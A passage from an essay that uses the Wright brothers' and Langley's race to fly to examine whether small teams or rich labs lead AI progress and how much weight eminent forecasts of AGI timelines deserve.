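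Many other small teams failed. Lilienthal died in 1896. Percy Pilcher, a British glider pilot whose work Wilbur asked Chanute about, died in 1899. Herring's small compressed-air machine managed only short hops. Chanute's history is largely a catalogue of failed attempts.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 small teams each have a 3 per cent chance of success, independently of one another, and that one rich project has a 30 per cent chance. The rich project is ten times as likely to succeed as any one small team. Yet the chance that at least one small team succeeds is about 60 per cent, because the chance that all 30 fail is 0.97³⁰, or about 0.4. It is therefore quite likely that some small team will succeed, even when money helps a great deal. Telling only the winner's story, without the teams that failed, is a case of hindsight selection.

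### A cheap idea or an expensive scale-up

The underlying disagreement is about what is missing. If it is an idea that someone can find and test without much money, many people might find it, and a rich institution has only a modest advantage. If people broadly know what to do and the difficulty is doing it on a huge scale, the rich institution should win.

Flight in 1900 was mostly a problem that took little money to solve. The Wrights' tests cost little, and a crude engine was enough for them. Langley spent much of his money on a better engine and a houseboat, neither of which helped him learn how to steer.

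Byrnes and Hallquist can each use the atomic bomb as an example because it was first one kind of problem and then the other. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933 at almost no cost. The Manhattan Project then had to build enormous factories to make enough uranium and plutonium for a few bombs.

AI has had its own cheap breakthroughs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network, AlexNet, in an image-recognition contest. They had trained it in about a week on two gaming graphics cards. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up, and the result led much of the field to switch to neural networks. Like the Wrights, they built on other people's work. Networks of this type dated from the 1980s, and the contest used more than a million photographs from a project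 led by Fei-Fei Li, who had paid tens of thousands of people online to label them. Google bought the three researchers' company a few months after the contest.

OpenAI's lead over Google in 2022 is a weaker example of a small team beating a rich institution. OpenAI had a few hundred employees when it released ChatGPT, and Google's own researchers had invented the transformer, the type of network ChatGPT used. But Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and built it a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips. OpenAI took the lead largely because it was more willing than Google to scale up the transformer and release the result to the public.

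As of December 2026, the companies with the leading AI models are all rich. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Google's Gemini 4 is also among the strongest public models. Anthropic started in 2021 as a small group of former OpenAI employees, so newcomers can catch up with the leaders, but they have to become rich to do it.

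*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) describes Anthropic's securities filing. The company had revenue of $17 billion in the quarter but made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. It has also committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That commitment shows what the company believes it needs, but doesn't prove it is right. Langley had a powerful engine, and his Aerodrome still failed. Some of the computing will also be used to serve customers instead of training new models.

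Better evidence comes from laboratories with less computing power. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind the leaders. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first in that group. This small gap suggests that good ideas spread quickly and that skill partly makes up for having fewer chips. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may also have helped these laboratories catch up.

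Moonshot doesn't seem to think that skill is enough. Chinese laboratories have been using Nvidia's chips through data centres abroad, which a US rule that took effect in November 2026 restricts. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access completely. These sources may have reasons to exaggerate, but losing the chips would hardly matter if ideas were the main bottleneck.

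For language models, Muehlhauser's guess has held up much better than Yudkowsky's. "Warm computers" helped enormously, well within the 35 years Muehlhauser had allowed. Yudkowsky's low opinion of government projects has held up better than his guess, since companies built all the leading models.

Byrnes's prediction is harder to check, because he expects the new method to look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes other methods. The rich laboratories employ many of the people most likely to think of it, and they could copy a published idea within weeks. But if the method really needs only one graphics card, thousands of other people could copy it too.

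## Should eminent predictions be discounted?

Writers on AI also use the story of 1903 to argue about when AGI will arrive. Shortly before the Wrights flew, several distinguished scientists and engineers called powered flight impossible or absurd. Since they were so wrong, these writers argue, experts who think AGI is decades away may deserve little trust either. But the doubters had reasons, and some equally eminent people disagreed with them.

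### The doubters' reasons

In 1888 Joseph LeConte, a geologist who later led the main American scientific association, argued from the weight of birds that flight has a weight limit. No bird above about 50 pounds can fly, he wrote, and the heaviest fliers, such as turkeys and bustards, struggle to get off the ground. LeConte mistook a limit on muscle for a limit on flight. The management scholars Felin and Holweg quote this argument and several like it in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). Langley's quarter-size model, which flew in August 1903, weighed about 53 pounds, more than LeConte's limit.

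Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known astronomers of the day, extended the argument in 1901. He pointed out that most fliers are insects and that the largest flier, the condor, weighs much less than a man and reportedly has trouble flying after a large meal. He concluded that no combination of materials could carry a man in flight. The problem of scale he identified was real and helped to break the Great Aerodrome, but it makes large aircraft difficult to build, not impossible.

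George Melville, the US Navy's chief engineer, argued from past failures. He wrote in the same year that there was no field where "so much inventive seed has been sown with so little return".

Physicists had a theoretical reason for doubt as well. Dahmen (2007), in *Boltzmann and the art of flying*, traces it to Newton, who treated air as a collection of separate particles. For a flat wing tilted at an angle θ to the wind, Newton's approach gives:

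lift = ρAv² sin²θ cos θ

drag = ρAv² sin³θ

Here ρ is the density of the air, A the area of the wing and v its speed. At a tilt of 5 degrees, the lift is less than 1 per cent of ρAv². Tilting the wing further increases the lift, but increases the drag faster. Real wings get far more lift than this at small angles, because air flows around them as a continuous fluid. According to Dahmen, a commission under Hermann von Helmholtz, the leading German physicist, had concluded that no machine heavier than air could fly. In 1906, three years after the Wrights' first flights, the Viennese physicist Franz Exner still expressed doubts in an official report.

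Lord Kelvin, the British physicist, also appears on most lists of doubters. He did decline an invitation to join the Aeronautical Society because he had no faith in flight, but people usually quote his most famous line on the subject without a source.

The best-known prediction of all is poor evidence about experts, because it was a journalist's joke at Langley's expense and wasn't based on any study. On 9 October 1903, two days after the Great Aerodrome's first crash, *The New York Times* published an editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". The writer suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in one to ten million years, reasoning sarcastically that if birds needed thousands of years to evolve useful wings, engineers would need far longer. On the same day, Orville Wright wrote in his diary that he and Wilbur had started assembling their machine,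 which flew 69 days later.

### Eminent people who expected flight soon

Anyone who ignored eminent people would also have missed some good forecasts. Langley wrote in 1897 that "the great universal highway overhead is now soon to be opened". He was right about flight but wrong about his own machine. He and Newcomb were both leading astronomers, so weighting opinions by scientific standing would have given their opposing forecasts about equal weight.

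The army board that funded Langley shared his optimism, then lost faith less than three months after the Wrights had flown. In 1905 it turned the brothers away too.

Ludwig Boltzmann, the Austrian physicist who helped found statistical mechanics, was among the optimists. In a July 1896 letter to a Vienna newspaper, translated by Dahmen, he predicted that within five years someone would make a long flight to a destination chosen in advance. His main evidence was Langley's steam model, which had flown two months earlier. He believed Langley's and Bell's reports that it was stable, and he thought light, powerful engines would soon be available. He added that the first such aircraft would not yet be of practical use.

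Boltzmann's estimate of five years was too short, since the Wrights flew after seven and nobody flew from one town to another until 1908. He also had a cause to promote. He wanted money for an Austrian inventor, Wilhelm Kress, and warned that America would otherwise succeed first. And he thought a large machine would be easier to stabilize than a small model, an assumption similar to the one that misled Langley's team. Even so, a reader who believed Boltzmann would have been much better prepared for 1903 than one who believed Newcomb.

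Boltzmann and Langley, who followed the experiments closely, forecast better than LeConte and Newcomb, who mostly argued from animals. But being close to the work did not guarantee a good forecast, since Wilbur Wright made one of the worst.

### Fifty years away

In a speech in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur confessed that in 1901 he had told Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. He said this had shocked him so much that he had avoided predictions ever since.

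Yudkowsky used the remark in 2017 to argue against waiting for a clear sign that AGI is near. He also cited the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and who oversaw the first one three years later. Yudkowsky thought a prediction of "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do this", which feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He did not claim that breakthroughs predicted to take fifty years always arrive in two.

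Yudkowsky had other reasons for distrusting long timelines. The date of a breakthrough depends on the people who know the most, so an average researcher's sense of difficulty is weak evidence about what the leading team will do next. Researchers also tend to judge difficulty by their current tools. He estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

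He also described asking a panel of AI experts, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50 to 60 per cent. Within months one had reached about 70, still short of 80 but much closer to it.

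This is a good argument against confidence, but it also applies to confident predictions of short timelines. Yudkowsky himself wrote that people can rarely predict the timing of such breakthroughs more than a year or two ahead.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, are less careful with the story. They present the fifty-year estimate as something "the Wright brothers famously claimed", although Wilbur said it privately to Orville and only admitted it publicly years later. They also introduce it by saying that experts often underestimate how long a breakthrough will take, but in all three of their historical examples, experts overestimated it. These errors don't undermine their practical point that AI developers should prepare for accidents early, because new abilities can arrive before anyone expects them.

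In 1901 Wilbur was an obscure bicycle maker, so the remark is no evidence against eminent people or institutions. It does show that an insider can be wrong. Wilbur was probably discouraged when he made it, because that summer's glider had produced much less lift than expected from the published tables. He didn't act as though he believed his forecast, and was soon testing wings in a wind tunnel.

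One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that such a miss need not be a mistake. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect about 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Suppose a breakthrough has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year. The average wait is then fifty years, however long people have already waited, and there is about a 4 per cent chance that it will come within the next two. Of every 25 forecasters who correctly said "fifty years on average", about one would look as foolish as Wilbur did, so judging forecasters as a group requires finding the other 24 as well.

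### What the crash should have changed

Felin and Holweg argue that good evidence can lead people to false conclusions. They say that anyone who weighed each opinion on flight by the standing of its source would have concluded that flight was impossible. Scientists had rejected it, Lilienthal had died trying, and Langley had just failed in public. "No rational Bayesian should have believed in heavier-than-air flight", they write, meaning nobody who adjusted their beliefs to the evidence by the rules of probability. In their account, the Wrights succeeded because they believed flight was possible before they had the evidence, then ran experiments to produce it.

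They quote Wilbur's line about being "afflicted" with the belief to show how irrational it looked at the time, and say it comes from a letter he sent to Langley in 1899. The line is from his May 1900 letter to Chanute, who hardly needed persuading, so it reads more like a joke between enthusiasts than an admission that the belief was irrational.

Their claim about Bayesians is wrong too, at least about the crash. Suppose that in September 1903 an observer thought there was a 30 per cent chance that someone would fly within a few years. New machines usually fail, so the observer might have given the Great Aerodrome an 80 per cent chance of crashing even if flight was near, and a 99 per cent chance if it was not. After the crash, the chance that flight was near becomes:

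(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.99) ≈ 0.26

With these illustrative numbers, the estimate falls only from 30 per cent to about 26. The crash was evidence against Langley's machine, but very weak evidence about anyone else's. For the crash to lower the estimate to 1 per cent, the observer would have had to believe that Langley was about 98 per cent certain to succeed if flight was near. Even the December crash should not have changed the estimate much, because Langley was testing the same machine with one small part altered.

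Opinions work in the same way. If eminent scientists call a technology distant almost as often when it is near as when it is far, their verdict should carry little weight. Treating their doubts as a sign that the technology is about to arrive would be just as mistaken as relying on them.

Felin and Holweg also understate the evidence for flight. Langley's models had flown, Lilienthal had glided for years before his fatal accident, and engines were getting lighter for their power, as Kokotajlo's data show. Boltzmann looked at some of this evidence and revised his expectations, much as a Bayesian should.

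Felin and Holweg admit that they "opportunistically selected" a case in which a belief that looked delusional turned out to be true. They also concede that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are ahead of their time and which are delusions, and note that the astronomer Tycho Brahe published extensive claims about astrology. Their larger aim was to show that language models can't produce new knowledge because they learn from existing text. What AI has since done in mathematics counts against that claim.

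### Which past cases to compare

Choosing flight as an example because it worked is another case of hindsight selection. A participant on an AI forum objected that the Wrights can't serve as the reference class for today's AGI researchers, because we know only in hindsight that they would succeed. The participant suggested using a society founded in 1863 to promote heavier-than-air flight, whose members had to wait forty years for it. Any members who expected to be flying within a decade were too optimistic, the opposite of Wilbur's error, but their predictions aren't remembered.

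The other person in the exchange agreed about the Wrights but drew a different lesson from the society. This person assumed that people who worked on flight as a whole had forecast it better than engineers who only knew about sails or bicycles. By the same logic, researchers who think about AGI should know more about when it will arrive than those who improve narrow AI systems. That is plausible, but neither person in the exchange knew what the society's members had predicted. People who join a society to promote flight are also likely to be optimists.

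Another forum writer said more bluntly that one side can cite the Wrights to show that experts are too cautious, and the other can ask what happened to flying cars. Optimists have been wrong about AI too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field and later a Nobel laureate, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Someone who collected only cases like his would conclude that eminent optimists shouldn't be trusted.

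The same writer recommended looking at physical quantities instead of historical comparisons. Measurements of atomic masses could have shown how powerful nuclear weapons would be, which no study of ordinary explosives could have done. The advice is sensible for estimating how big a change might be, but it helps less with predicting when it will happen. It also depends on choosing the right quantity. LeConte used the weight of birds and reached the wrong answer.

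### Forecasts with scores

A fairer test would collect forecasts before anyone knew the outcome and then score all of them. This isn't yet possible for AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI because it has not arrived. They cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analysed 95 predictions about AI timelines and found experts' predictions "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Sarma and colleagues also see no empirical basis for choosing between AI researchers, who know the subject, and "superforecasters", who have a proven record of predicting other things.

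The Forecasting Research Institute tested both groups on shorter-range questions in a 2022 tournament, and in 2025 it reviewed the questions whose answers were known by then. Overall, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI. The typical superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical expert expected it in 2030, but AI reached that level in July 2025. The participants were too optimistic about some climate technologies, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

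This is much better evidence than a list of famous mistakes, and it doesn't support a general rule of discounting experts' predictions. The experts were too cautious about the Olympiad, but less so than the forecasters with the best records. The results on climate technology also suggest that forecasters are not always too pessimistic about new developments.

Surveys of AI researchers cover more people but have other problems. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, note that people who answer a survey about AGI probably already take the idea seriously. In the polls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. Fisher and Severini also argue that long-range AI forecasts depend on beliefs about history, such as whether technological growth speeds up or levels off,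 and that knowing how to build AI gives nobody special authority on such questions.

How a question is asked can change experts' forecasts by decades. Yudkowsky cites a survey of researchers who had presented at two AI conferences in 2015. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening within 44 years. Others were asked the nearly identical question of when all occupations could be automated, and they put the 50 per cent mark at 121 years. A reader pointed out that the second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have made their final answer later. Even so, people with a firm view of the future shouldn't be swayed so easily by earlier questions.

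Predicted dates also change quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that in the latest large survey, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The shift toward earlier dates is informative, but the year itself is of little use.

### When the eminent say "soon"

In late 2026, some of the most eminent people in AI are optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg provisionally gives "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

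The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an explosion of progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts concern different things, so the gap may be smaller than the dates suggest, though still wide.

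Anyone who consistently discounts eminent opinion should now give less weight to Hassabis and Legg's forecasts and expect longer timelines. People usually tell the story of the Wrights to support the opposite conclusion. A rule that discounts eminent people only when they are skeptical would avoid this result, but the main argument for it rests on a handful of cases like flight.

There are better reasons to be wary of the optimists than their fame. The leaders of AI companies benefit when investors believe that AGI is close, just as Boltzmann hoped his forecast would bring in money for Kress. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can also affect what happens, because optimism attracts money and talent. Langley's project grew because the army was optimistic and ended because of ridicule, whereas the Wrights paid for their own work and could ignore both.

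On the other hand, the leading AI companies have unreleased models, so their staff know things that outsiders don't. If the best-informed people determine when a breakthrough comes, as Yudkowsky argued, the staff's opinions should count for more. An insider's prediction of "soon" is more informative than one of "fifty years", because an insider who says "soon" may have seen a way to do it, while one who says "fifty years" may just not have found it yet. But insiders can be wrong about having found a way, as Langley was.

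Insiders don't all agree, either. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AGI was a decade away, and late that year Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

Legg's forecast at least has a deadline, the end of 2027, but a single outcome would not prove much for or against a 65 per cent forecast. We could judge whom to believe far better from a long run of smaller predictions by the same people, like the ones Yudkowsky asked the panel for.
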